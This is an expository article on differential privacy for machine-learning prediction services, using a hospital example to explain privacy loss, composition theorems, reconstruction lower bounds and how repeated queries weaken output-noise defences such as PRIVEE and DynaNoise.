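# Differential privacy under repeated queries: how privacy loss adds up, and why attackers that train their own models weaken output noise

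## What does differential privacy promise when a model gives one answer?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computations on personal data. An algorithm meets it if every possible output is almost as likely without any one person's record in the data as with it, and algorithms do this by adding random noise. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) traces the concept to the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, who discovered that an outsider who collects enough approximate statistics about a dataset can rebuild almost all of it. By 2019, the standard's users included Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019, *Gaussian Differential Privacy*). *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives official advice from NIST, the US standards agency, on judging claims of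 differential privacy.

Much of the theory concerns databases that answer statistical questions, but a machine-learning model behind an online interface raises the same problem. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records. A user submits a description of a new patient and receives the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the patient has a disease. The user can't see the records or the model's parameters. But the scores depend on the records, and large models memorise some of their training data, so a malicious user can try to infer information about the hospital's patients from the scores. Security researchers call the model targeted by such an attack the victim model.

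The hospital can add noise during training or to the model's answers. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) calls these private training and private prediction. In private training, the hospital adds noise while fitting the model, usually to the gradients, the small corrections that move the parameters at each step. The resulting parameters are differentially private, so users may query the model as many times as they like. In private prediction, the hospital trains however it likes and protects only the answers. In the simplest version, output perturbation, the service adds a random number to each score and leaves the model unchanged. Zhu and colleagues see two advantages in this approach. An image classifier with millions of parameters may output only a thousand numbers per query, and a small change in the training data barely moves those numbers even when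 it moves the parameters a lot. However, every answer releases a little more about the data, so the protection weakens with each query.

### The definition

Call two training sets neighbours if one of them is the other plus a single record. (Some authors instead replace one record with another, which changes the numbers by a factor of two at most.) Let M be the whole procedure that turns a training set and a query into a noisy score. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, define M as (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

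Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The data are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the noise. The two neighbouring datasets can be swapped, so the limit applies in both directions. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so including one patient's record in the training set can make any outcome at most about 10% more likely. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

The δ term allows for exceptions and must be very small. An algorithm that ignores the query and publishes one random record from a training set of n records satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it exposes someone every time it runs. Dwork and Roth call values of δ near 1/n very dangerous, and Vadhan interprets δ as an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure. A δ of 10^-5, a common choice, is tolerable for a training set of a few thousand records but far too large for one of a million.

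Dwork and Roth give a short argument that a service cannot protect privacy without randomness. Suppose a service that adds no noise gives different answers on two datasets. If we turn one dataset into the other by changing one record at a time, at least one of those changes must alter the answer. An attacker who knows that the data are either the version just before that change or the version just after it, and who knows all the other records, can then work out the remaining record from the answer.

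The definition covers all outputs at once. For one particular output y, the quantity to look at is the privacy loss,

ln( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] ),

the logarithm of how much likelier y is with the record than without it. (For continuous noise, probability densities take the place of the probabilities.) A positive loss is evidence that the record is in the training set, and a negative loss is evidence that it is not. If the loss stays between −ε and ε for every output, the procedure is ε-differentially private with δ = 0. If it strays outside that range with probability at most δ, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

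### How much noise one answer needs

The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the answer before noise is added. This sensitivity, written Δ, is the largest difference between the true answers on any two neighbouring training sets. It is easy to calculate for an average over a database, but not for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point out that computing sensitivity exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known, and that tight bounds exist only for restricted kinds of learner.

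The usual way around this is to design the service so that one record can change the answer only by a limited amount. The hospital could split its records into 100 separate groups, train one model on each group, and return the average of the 100 scores. Each patient's record is in only one group, so it affects only one model. Since scores run from 0 to 1, the record can change that model's score by at most 1 and the average by at most 0.01. We can therefore use 0.01 as the sensitivity of the hospital's service for every query.

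Two kinds of noise are standard. Laplace noise has density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), a sharp peak with tails that fall off exponentially. Over any distance Δ this density changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), so choosing b = Δ/ε gives ε-differential privacy with no δ at all. Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve with standard deviation σ, falls off faster and faster in the tails. The ratio between two shifted bell curves therefore grows without limit far from the centre, and no finite ε covers every output. It needs a δ to absorb the extremes. Dwork and Roth prove that for ε below 1 it is enough to take

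σ ≥ (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Suppose the hospital uses Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, and a user asks for an average score that would be 0.70 without one patient, Alice, and 0.71 with her. If the user receives the answer y, the privacy loss is y − 0.705. An answer of 0.80 therefore has a loss of 0.095, which means it is about 10% more likely if Alice's record is included. An answer of 0.60 would have a loss of −0.105, which is similarly weak evidence that her record is absent.

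What governs the whole calculation is the ratio of sensitivity to noise,

μ = Δ/σ = 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

Dong and colleagues show that detecting one person's record behind Gaussian noise is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a number came from a bell curve centred at 0 or from one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1. At μ = 0.1 the two curves lie almost on top of each other. They also give the exact exchange rate between μ and the older pair of parameters. With Φ for the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls below a given value, the smallest δ that goes with a given ε is

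δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

At δ = 10^-5, this puts the hospital's ε at about 0.34. The simpler sufficient condition from Dwork and Roth gives 0.48 for the same noise, so a reported ε can reflect the accounting method as much as the protection.

Post-processing cannot increase the privacy loss. Anything computed from a released answer, without going back to the training data, keeps the same (ε, δ) bound. The hospital can therefore clip a noisy score of 1.04 to 1, and a user can feed the score to any program, including one that trains a model on it.

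### From ε to a guess

A ratio of probabilities is easier to interpret as an attacker's odds of guessing correctly. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether Alice's record goes into the training set. The attacker knows Alice's record, every other record and the algorithm, sees the output, and has to guess whether Alice's record was included. Deciding whether a given record was in the training data is called membership inference, and this version heavily favours the attacker.

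Write a for the false-alarm rate, the probability that the attacker guesses "in" when the record is out, and m for the miss rate, the probability of guessing "out" when it is in. Differential privacy forces

a + e^ε · m ≥ 1 − δ and m + e^ε · a ≥ 1 − δ.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, simply add the two lines, which gives (a + m)(1 + e^ε) ≥ 2(1 − δ). With a fair coin the attacker errs with probability (a + m)/2, so the chance of a correct guess is at most

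1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

Zhu and colleagues calculate that the attacker is right at most 73.11% of the time at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, and at most 52.50% at ε = 0.1 with the same δ. Someone who never saw the output would be right 50% of the time. These limits hold for any attacker, whatever their computing power or outside knowledge about Alice, but they rise quickly with ε. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that ε below 10 is a common rule of thumb in deep learning, and that at ε of about 10 the formula allows a success rate above 99%.

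Real attackers rarely start from the even odds of a fair coin, and *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) gives a bound for the general case. If the record had probability p of being in the training set before the attack, and δ is 0, then an attacker who says it was in the set is correct with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε) · (1 − p)/p). For example, if ε = 1 and the target had a 1% chance of having been a patient, an attacker who declares the target a patient is right at most 2.7% of the time.

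For the hospital's single answer there is no need for a ceiling, because the best guess can be computed outright. The attacker's best rule is to draw a line halfway between 0.70 and 0.71 and guess "in" whenever the answer falls above it. If Alice's record is in, the answer falls above the line unless the noise is below −0.005, which is a twentieth of its standard deviation. The rule is therefore right with probability

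Φ(μ/2) = Φ(0.05) ≈ 52%.

An attacker who wants few false alarms does no better. If they wrongly flag 1% of the records outside the training set, they correctly flag 1.3% of the records in it.

Putting the hospital's ε of 0.34 into the general formula instead gives a ceiling of about 58%. The formula is correct, but the pair (0.34, 10^-5) only summarizes what Gaussian noise does, and the summary loses information. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, describe a summary that lost much more information. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61, at δ = 10^-10, for the population counts that states use to redraw voting districts after the 2020 census. That pair alone places almost no limit on an attacker. Terada and colleagues went back to the Bureau's original accounting, which was in a form suited to Gaussian noise, and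 found that at a 1% false-alarm rate the protection matched a pure ε of about 4.25. That is much better, though it would still let an attacker catch up to 70% of the members at that rate. For plain Gaussian noise, μ loses no information, so it is the safer number to use in later calculations.

### Three things an attacker may want

Alice's membership is one of several things an attacker might target. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists membership inference, model extraction and property inference separately. In model extraction, the attacker wants a copy of the model or its behaviour, perhaps to avoid paying for it. In property inference, the attacker wants a fact about the training population as a whole, such as the share of the hospital's patients who smoke. Of the three, the guarantee above concerns only membership inference.

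Differential privacy deliberately allows people to learn facts about a population, because they could learn nothing from a service that hid such facts. Dwork and Roth use the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, and the smoker may feel exposed, but differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker.

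Facts about a population can still reveal who is in the training set. The guessing bound assumes that a coin flip decides whether Alice's record is included, while every other record stays the same. Humphries and colleagues studied what happens when members share a trait that outsiders lack, such as coming from one health region. An attacker who can tell that the model learned from that region can make a good guess about everyone who lives there, even if no single record reveals the region. They ran off-the-shelf attacks on models trained on six real datasets. When they used a clustering algorithm to divide members from non-members, some attacks identified membership perfectly, even though the models had been trained with differential privacy. They note that this does not break differential privacy, which limits what one record adds, because the leak came from the other records.

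Noise that protects Alice does not necessarily prevent someone from copying the model. The noise needed to hide her record is proportional to how much that record can change the answer, and that amount shrinks as the service uses more data. If the hospital had enough records to train 10,000 separate models instead of 100, one record could move the average by only 0.0001. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would then give the same μ of 0.1 and the same 52% chance of a correct guess. Alice would be as safe as before, but a copier would get scores accurate to within a few thousandths.

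## How does the guarantee weaken as the number of queries grows?

With a single answer, the hospital's noise limits an attacker to a 52% chance of guessing correctly whether Alice's record is in the training set. Each further answer gives the attacker more evidence. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and may know how many of its staff are having treatment for cancer. The count on any one day doesn't identify anyone. But if the count rises by one on the day a new employee starts work, the employer can compare it with the previous count and work out that the new employee is the patient.

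Differential privacy has rules, called composition theorems, for calculating the total privacy loss from several answers. Different theorems can give very different totals for the same service, so anyone reading a reported ε needs to know which one produced it.

### Adding up the worst cases

Suppose the service releases k answers and draws fresh noise for each one. For a given training set and given queries, the noisy answers are then independent, so the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. The same goes for the ratio between the two neighbouring datasets:

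Pr[M(D) = (y₁, …, yₖ)] / Pr[M(D′) = (y₁, …, yₖ)] = r₁ · r₂ · … · rₖ,

where rᵢ is the ratio for the i-th answer alone. If each answer is ε-differentially private, every factor lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the product lies between e^(−kε) and e^(kε). The sequence as a whole is therefore kε-differentially private. This rule is basic composition. In terms of logarithms, the privacy losses of the answers add up. If each answer also has a δ, the δs add up too, and the total is (kε, kδ).

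If the hospital uses Laplace noise with b = 0.1 for now, each answer is 0.1-differentially private with no δ, because the sensitivity is 0.01. The ε values add up to 1 after ten answers, 10 after 100, and 1,000 after 10,000. The guarantee is practically empty after 100 answers, because it then allows one person's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

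Steinke shows that no better rule exists if the bound has to cover every possible output. Suppose Alice's record raises each true answer by the full 0.01. If all the noisy answers land above both candidate true values, each one is the strongest possible evidence that Alice is in the data, and the total loss is exactly kε. But this requires all k noise draws to be positive, which has probability 2^(−k). That is about one in a thousand for ten answers and below 10^(−30) for 100. A rule that may ignore very rare events can therefore give a much tighter bound.

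### Why the total usually stays below the worst case

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved the rule that most textbooks now call advanced composition. If each of k answers is ε-differentially private, then for any δ′ > 0 the whole sequence is (ε′, δ′)-differentially private with

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

Some answers suggest that Alice's record is in the data and others suggest that it is not, so much of the evidence cancels. For example, suppose a procedure reports either "in" or "out", and reports "in" with probability 0.525 if Alice's record is in the data and 0.475 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is about e^0.1, so the procedure is 0.1-differentially private. When Alice's record is in the data, the privacy loss is +0.1 with probability 0.525 and −0.1 with probability 0.475. The average loss is therefore only 0.005,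 a twentieth of the worst case.

Something similar holds for every ε-differentially private answer. Write P(y) and Q(y) for the probability of answer y with and without Alice's record. If her record is in, the average loss is the sum of P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over all y, a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence and that is never negative. The same goes for the average loss with P and Q swapped. Adding the two averages gives the sum over y of

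(P(y) − Q(y)) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

The logarithm is at most ε in size, and the difference P(y) − Q(y) is at most (e^ε − 1) times the smaller of the two probabilities. Those smaller probabilities sum to at most 1 over all outputs y, so the two averages add up to at most ε(e^ε − 1). Neither average is negative, so each is also at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is about 0.0105 for ε = 0.1.

So the total loss is a sum of k random terms, each at most ε in size and each with an average of at most ε(e^ε − 1). Azuma's inequality, a standard result about such sums, limits how far the total can stray: the probability that it exceeds

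kε(e^ε − 1) + zε√k

is at most e^(−z²/2). Choosing z = √(2 ln(1/δ′)) makes this probability δ′ and gives the formula above.

The total loss therefore exceeds ε′ with probability at most δ′, which is enough for (ε′, δ′)-differential privacy. If each of the k answers has its own δ, the total δ becomes kδ + δ′.

With ε = 0.1 per answer and δ′ = 10^-5, the advanced rule bounds the total privacy loss at about 5.9 for 100 answers, compared with 10 under the basic rule, and at about 153 for 10,000 answers, compared with 1,000. For ten answers, the advanced rule gives 1.6, which is worse than the basic rule's 1. It gives the lower bound from 29 answers onward.

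Under advanced composition, ε grows with the square root of the number of queries, k, only at first, though people often describe all of its growth this way. The square-root term describes the random spread of the total loss, and the other term describes its steady drift toward the truth. At these settings the drift term is larger after about 2,000 answers, and from then on the total grows almost in proportion to k.

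### Queries that depend on earlier answers

An attacker can choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. For example, someone who sees a high score for a patient resembling Alice can ask next about a patient who resembles her even more. The privacy losses are then no longer independent, because the second query depends on the noise in the first answer.

The proof still holds when the attacker bases each query on earlier answers, because Azuma's inequality doesn't require the terms to be independent, only that each has a limited size and a limited average given everything that came before. Once the attacker has seen the first i answers and chosen the next query, the service adds fresh noise to its answer, so the loss is again at most ε in size and at most ε(e^ε − 1) on average. Clever choices can make each answer only as informative as these limits allow.

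Dwork and colleagues prove their theorem against an even stronger attacker. In each round, the attacker picks two neighbouring databases, a query, and a private procedure for answering it. A hidden bit, the same in every round, determines which database the procedure uses, and the attacker tries to work out the bit. Because the databases may change from round to round, the theorem also covers a person whose data is in many databases. Dwork and Roth give the example of Bob, whose data ends up in 10,000 databases over his lifetime, each with an administrator who may know nothing of the others. To keep Bob's total privacy loss to about 1, except with probability e^(−32), each database needs an ε of about 1/800, compared with 1/10,000 under the basic rule.

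Some methods do less well when queries are adaptive, though. *Make Up Your Mind* (Bun, Steinke and Ullman, 2019) compares services that receive all the queries in one batch with services that must answer each query before seeing the next. If the queries can be any questions about what share of the records has some property, the best achievable accuracy is essentially the same in both cases. But the paper also constructs a special family of such queries for which the gap is exponential. From n records, a private algorithm can answer a batch of about 2^√n of these queries, but no private algorithm can reliably answer even some constant multiple of n² of them when they arrive one at a time. In the simplest sequence from this family, each query reveals the answers to all the earlier ones, so an algorithm that sees the whole batch has to incur privacy loss only on the last. The family is contrived,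 but an online service like the hospital's is in the less favourable position because its users expect an answer before they ask the next question.

### Sharper ways of counting

The advanced rule is valid but overstates the privacy loss. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes it as asymptotically correct but not exact. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) found the exact bound for k procedures, when we know only that each is (ε, δ)-differentially private, by identifying the worst case. With δ = 0, no such procedure leaks more than the biased coin above, so the optimal bound is the total privacy loss from k such coins.

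To calculate it, write Z for the total loss of the k coins. The smallest δ that goes with a given ε′ is the average value of

max(0, 1 − e^(ε′ − Z)).

Kairouz and colleagues also give a simpler, slightly looser formula. Its square-root term is the same as the advanced rule's, but its drift term is kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), about half as large, because the coin's average loss at ε = 0.1 is 0.005 rather than 0.0105. The table shows the total ε from each rule when every answer is 0.1-differentially private and the total δ is 10^-5.

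| Answers | Basic rule | Advanced rule | Kairouz and colleagues, simple formula | Kairouz and colleagues, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 | 98 | 92 |

For ten answers, a tighter bound can improve very little on the basic rule. Ten coins all land on the "in" side with probability 0.0016, far more than 10^-5, so a bound with δ = 10^-5 has to include that case.

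The exact theorem is harder to use when the answers have different values of ε and δ. Jack Murtagh and Salil Vadhan extended it to that case, but Vadhan notes that computing the exact bound is then #P-complete, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem uses only the pair (ε, δ) for each answer, which loses most of the information about the hospital's Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 0.1. To keep the total δ at 10^-5 over 100 answers, the hospital has to give each answer a δ of about 10^-7, which gives a single answer an ε of about 0.45. The basic rule then gives a total ε of 45, and the simple formula from Kairouz and colleagues gives about 33, but the true total is 4.4. Both results are too high because a loss of 0.45 is rare and extreme for a single answer, while the theorems have to treat it as ordinary.

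The remedy is to keep track of the whole distribution of the privacy loss and convert to ε and δ once, at the end. For Gaussian noise this is easy. Steinke shows that the loss of one answer itself follows a bell curve, with mean μ²/2 and variance μ², where μ is the ratio of sensitivity to noise. In the hospital's case, μ = 0.1, so the mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Means and variances of independent terms add up, so after k answers the total loss follows a bell curve with mean kμ²/2 and variance kμ². That is exactly the loss of a single answer with a ratio of

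μ√k.

This is the composition rule of Gaussian differential privacy, the framework that defines the μ Dong and colleagues use. It gives the exact total privacy loss when the queries are fixed in advance, and an upper bound when the attacker chooses them adaptively.

Other kinds of noise rarely have such a tidy loss distribution, and two popular definitions deal with this by bounding its moments. Rényi differential privacy fixes a number α > 1 and records a bound R on

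ln(average of e^((α − 1)Z)) / (α − 1),

where Z is again the privacy loss. For independent answers, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so the bounds simply add up. At the end, Markov's inequality turns the total R into an ordinary guarantee with ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). The service can track several values of α at once and use whichever gives the smallest ε.

Concentrated differential privacy, in its most common version, covers all values of α with one number. It requires R to be at most αρ for every α, which is what Gaussian noise with ρ = μ²/2 satisfies exactly. The hospital has ρ = 0.005 per answer and therefore 0.5 after 100 answers. The best choice of α gives

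ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

which comes to 5.3 at δ = 10^-5. This is a little above the true 4.4, because Markov's inequality is not tight. But the bookkeeping consists of adding one number per answer, and there is no need to split δ among the answers in advance.

Numerical accounting removes the remaining slack. Steinke proves that the distribution of the total loss is the convolution of the loss distributions of the single answers, as it is for any sum of independent random quantities. A computer can tabulate each distribution on a fine grid, convolve them, and compute δ from the max formula above. The result is a valid bound if the computer always rounds losses up. This method also works when a service mixes several kinds of noise.

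When there are many answers and each leaks little, the combined guarantee of sufficiently well-behaved procedures approaches that of Gaussian noise. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes this result by Dong and colleagues, which resembles the central limit theorem. In the figures above, 100 biased coins with ε = 0.1 have a total privacy loss of 4.3, close to the 4.4 for 100 Gaussian answers with μ = 0.1. The Gaussian guarantee is a convenient approximation, but it may slightly understate the loss, so a service that promises a strict limit is better off with a numerical bound.

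### The hospital after 10,000 answers

With Gaussian noise of 0.1, the hospital's μ is 1 after 100 answers. An attacker who knows what each score would be with and without Alice's record can add up the losses and guess "in" if the total is positive. This guess is right with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. After 1,000 answers, μ is 3.2 and the guess is right 94% of the time. After 10,000 answers, μ is 10 and the guess is wrong about three times in ten million.

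As with the single answer, ε overstates the danger. After 100 answers, ε is 4.4, and the general guessing formula allows a success rate of almost 99%, but the best attack achieves only 69%.

The calculation assumes that Alice's record moves every answer by the full 0.01. If her record shifts the i-th score by Δᵢ, the attacker's actual μ is

√(Δ₁² + … + Δₖ²) / σ.

If only 100 of the 10,000 queries concerned patients whose scores Alice's record can influence, and her record moved each of those scores by 0.01, μ would be 1 instead of 10. Histograms show the same effect. Vadhan points out that replacing one person's record changes only two bars of a histogram, so a data holder can publish any number of bars with the same privacy loss as publishing two. The hospital, by contrast, has no guaranteed limit on how many scores one record can influence, and an attacker targeting Alice will ask about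 patients like her.

We can also run the calculation backwards. To hold μ at a chosen value over k answers, the hospital needs noise with standard deviation

σ = Δ√k / μ.

For μ = 1 and k = 10,000, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Scores range from 0 to 1, so a true score of 0.70 comes back outside that range more than 60% of the time, which makes the answer useless to a doctor.

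The hospital can instead lower the sensitivity by training more models. With ten times as many models, it can give 100 times as many answers at the same noise and the same μ. But it would need far more patients or much smaller groups, and models trained on small groups are worse.

### Is the growth an artefact of the proofs?

With independent Gaussian noise, privacy loss really does grow with the number of queries. The 69% and 94% figures are the accuracies of an attack that anyone with the right background knowledge can carry out. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that no other attack on the same answers is more accurate. The simplest such attack averages repeated answers to the same question. A service might avoid this growth by adding noise in some other way, but two families of theorems limit how much any method can reduce it.

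The older result is the reconstruction theorem that Dinur and Nissim published in 2003. It concerns a database of n people, each with one secret bit, such as whether they have a certain disease. A query names a group of people, and the true answer is the number of people in the group whose bit is 1, divided by n. If a service answers the query for every possible group with an error of at most α, an attacker can recover all but a fraction 4α of the bits.

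Vadhan gives a short proof. The attacker searches for any list of bits that agrees with all the published answers to within α. The search must succeed, since the true list is one such list. For the group of people whose true bit is 1, the attacker's list and the true list both give answers within α of the published one, so these two answers differ by at most 2α. On this group, the lists differ only where the attacker wrote 0 in place of 1, so there are at most 2αn such mistakes. The same argument for everyone else shows that the attacker wrote 1 in place of 0 at most 2αn times. The attacker therefore makes at most 4αn mistakes in total, so with α = 1/40, at least 90% of the bits are right.

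This version needs an answer for each of the 2^n possible groups. Dinur and Nissim's second theorem needs only n queries, but it requires more accurate answers. If a service answers n randomly chosen queries to within c/√n, for some constant c, an attacker can again recover at least 90% of the bits. This works because two lists that differ in more than a tenth of their places typically disagree by about √n people on a random group, so small errors can't hide the difference. The attack uses linear programming and runs fast. A later version by Dwork, McSherry and Talwar works even if up to about 23% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong.

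No service with a reasonable differential privacy guarantee can allow this. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula from the previous section caps an attacker's success on any one person's bit at 76%, below the 90% in the attack. So any private method must make errors larger than c/√n on some of those n queries. Independent noise comes close to this minimum error, because each query has sensitivity 1/n, so n answers at μ = 1 need noise of √n/n = 1/√n.

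That leaves open whether a service could answer many more queries if it tolerated larger errors. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2018), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, studied databases in which each record has d yes/no attributes and each query asks for the share of "yes" on one attribute. They proved that a private algorithm can give all d shares to within 1/3 only if the number of records n is at least about √d, up to logarithmic factors. So a private algorithm can answer only about n² of these queries on n records, even if errors of nearly 1/3 are acceptable. The theorem requires ε to be at most a constant and δ to be small compared with 1/n. Without the privacy requirement, a sample of about log d records is enough to estimate all the shares in the population to the same accuracy.

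Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, a tool against film piracy. A studio hides a 0 or 1 in each scene of every customer's copy. Customers who want to resell the film may splice their copies together, but in any scene where all their copies have the same mark, the spliced copy must have it too. A fingerprinting code chooses the marks so that the studio can identify at least one culprit from the spliced copy and almost never accuses an innocent customer. The best codes, due to Gábor Tardos, need roughly n² scenes for n customers.

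Each customer's marks can be treated as a record in a database, with one attribute per scene. An algorithm that accurately reports the share of 1s for each attribute must give a number near 1 when everybody's mark is 1 and near 0 when everybody's mark is 0. Rounding its answers therefore produces a valid spliced copy, and the studio's tracing method will identify somebody in the database. If that person's record is removed, a differentially private algorithm behaves almost the same, so the tracing method would still accuse that person with noticeable probability, even though they are now innocent. The code rules this out, so the algorithm can't be both private and accurate.

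One might suspect that such databases are too artificial to matter. But Bun, Ullman and Vadhan prove the same limit for records drawn at random from a population in which the attributes are independent and have unknown frequencies. Steinke and Ullman later sharpened the bound. According to Vadhan, they showed that for d attributes the error must be at least of the order of

√(d ln(1/δ)) / (εn),

unless it is so large that the answers are worthless. This matches what the best known noise-adding methods achieve, apart from a very slowly growing factor. So when the queries are unrelated to each other, the growth with the square root of the number of answers is a fact about privacy and not about anyone's proof technique.

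The hospital's figures fit this pattern, since it averages 100 models and its noise reached the full width of the score after 100², or 10,000, answers. Both lower bounds, however, are theorems about questions that count people directly, not about classifiers. A user who submits a patient's description can't choose which of the hospital's records to count, so the theorems don't show that 10,000 accurate scores would expose the hospital's patients. They do show that no general method can answer n² arbitrary questions about n records both accurately and privately, so a service can do better only by exploiting something specific about its questions.

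### Methods that reuse what they have already revealed

A service can use the answers to some simple statistical queries to narrow down the answers to others. For example, the number of patients who smoke and the number over 60 limit how many smokers can be over 60. Private multiplicative weights, which Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2010, uses these relationships, and Vadhan explains how it works.

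The algorithm keeps a guess at the whole database as a weight for every possible type of record, starting with equal weights. For each query, it computes an answer from the guess and checks, with some noise, whether this is close to the true answer. If so, it releases the answer from the guess. Otherwise, it releases the true answer plus fresh noise and adjusts the weights so that the guess would have given a closer answer.

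The service makes at most about ln|X|/α² adjustments, however many queries arrive, where |X| is the number of possible record types and α is the error that the service tolerates. This is because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real data and the guess starts at no more than ln|X|, falls by at least a constant times α² with each adjustment, and can't go below zero. Each run of successful guesses between adjustments adds only a fixed amount of privacy loss, whether it has ten queries or a million. The algorithm compares every gap between the real and guessed answers with the same noisy threshold, so the run depends only on its largest gap, which one record can change by at most 1/n. Advanced composition therefore applies to the adjustments, not the queries.

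As a result, the error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of queries. Squaring the number of queries, say from 10,000 to 100 million, multiplies the error by about 1.4. This is consistent with the fingerprinting bound because the error also depends on |X|, which is 2^d for records with d yes/no attributes. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan show that the method is close to the best possible for large sets of arbitrary counting queries.

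The algorithm doesn't help the hospital much. It has to store and update a weight for every possible record, which means about a billion weights for 30 yes/no attributes and is infeasible for medical images. It also requires each query to be an average, over the records, of a function that the service can compute for one record at a time. A neural network's score isn't such an average, because training mixes the influence of all the records.

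## Can an attacker cancel the noise by asking again?

An attacker can cancel most of the noise if the service draws new noise for every answer. Suppose a user sends the hospital the same patient description again and again. The true score stays at 0.70 while the noise varies, so the errors partly cancel when the user averages the answers. The average of k answers still contains noise, but with a standard deviation of only

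0.1/√k.

The remaining noise is 0.02 after 25 answers, 0.01 after 100 and 0.001 after 10,000. After 100 answers, it is no larger than the influence of a single record.

This is the same √k as in the composition bound. Dividing the 0.01 change in the score by the standard deviation of the averaged noise, 0.1/√k, gives 0.1√k, which is the hospital's μ after k answers. The two match exactly because the total privacy loss depends only on the average of the answers. If Alice's record moves the score from 0.70 to 0.71, the best possible attacker guesses that she is in the data whenever the average exceeds 0.705. With about 1,100 repeats, that guess is right 95% of the time.

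An attacker who only wants the score needs far fewer answers. The average of 16 answers is within 0.05 of the true score 95% of the time. Differential privacy is meant to hide Alice's effect on the score, not the score itself. Some other defences add noise to hide the score, and they fail after far fewer answers.

### Noise with hard edges is easier to remove

With other kinds of noise, an attacker can do better than averaging. For Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak, the median of many answers has about 30% less error than their average.

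Noise with a fixed maximum protects Alice much less than Gaussian noise does. Suppose the hospital used uniform noise between −0.173 and 0.173, which also has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true score is 0.70 without Alice and 0.71 with her, an answer below 0.537 proves that she is not in the data, and an answer above 0.873 proves that she is. Each answer has a 2.9% chance of proving whether she is in the data, so 100 answers include such a proof about 95% of the time. With Gaussian noise, an attacker with 100 answers can only guess correctly 69% of the time.

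Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025) prove that their defence, PRIVEE, has this weakness. PRIVEE is designed for several organisations that hold different facts about the same people and run a model together without pooling those facts. Each participant sees the model's probabilities, and a dishonest one can use them to reconstruct the others' data. To defend against this, PRIVEE multiplies each probability by a fresh random factor, chosen so that the classes stay in the same order. The factors come from a publicly known range, so an attacker can repeat a query, take the smallest value returned for each probability and divide it by the smallest possible factor to estimate the original.

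After T queries, the error of this estimate is proportional to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for an average. Madabushi and colleagues give the example of a model with two classes whose true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Under their formula, the expected error on the 0.8 is 0.067 after three queries and less than 0.0003 after 1,000. They also simulated up to 1,000 repeats on one input from each of two image datasets, at four noise strengths. The measured errors followed the formula and fell towards zero at every strength.

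A service can use the same analysis to decide how many repeats to allow. In the two-class example, to keep the attacker's chance of finding the 0.8 to within 0.01 at or below 50%, the service can answer at most 18 identical queries. To keep it at or below 10%, the service can answer at most two. Madabushi and colleagues recommend limiting repeats and checking for repeated inputs. They state that PRIVEE has no differential-privacy guarantee.

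### Defences that assume nobody asks twice

Some defences assume that repeated queries are rare. DynaNoise, proposed by Forough and Haddadi (2025) in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, adds Gaussian noise to a classifier's logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. It adds more noise when the model is more confident, because confident answers tend to reveal more about membership in the training data. It then flattens the probabilities by dividing the noisy logits by a constant, the temperature.

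On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, six membership attacks were right 61–64% of the time without a defence and 50–53% of the time with DynaNoise. The classifier's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. DynaNoise was less effective on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs, where one attack's success rate fell only from 60.0% to 59.4%.

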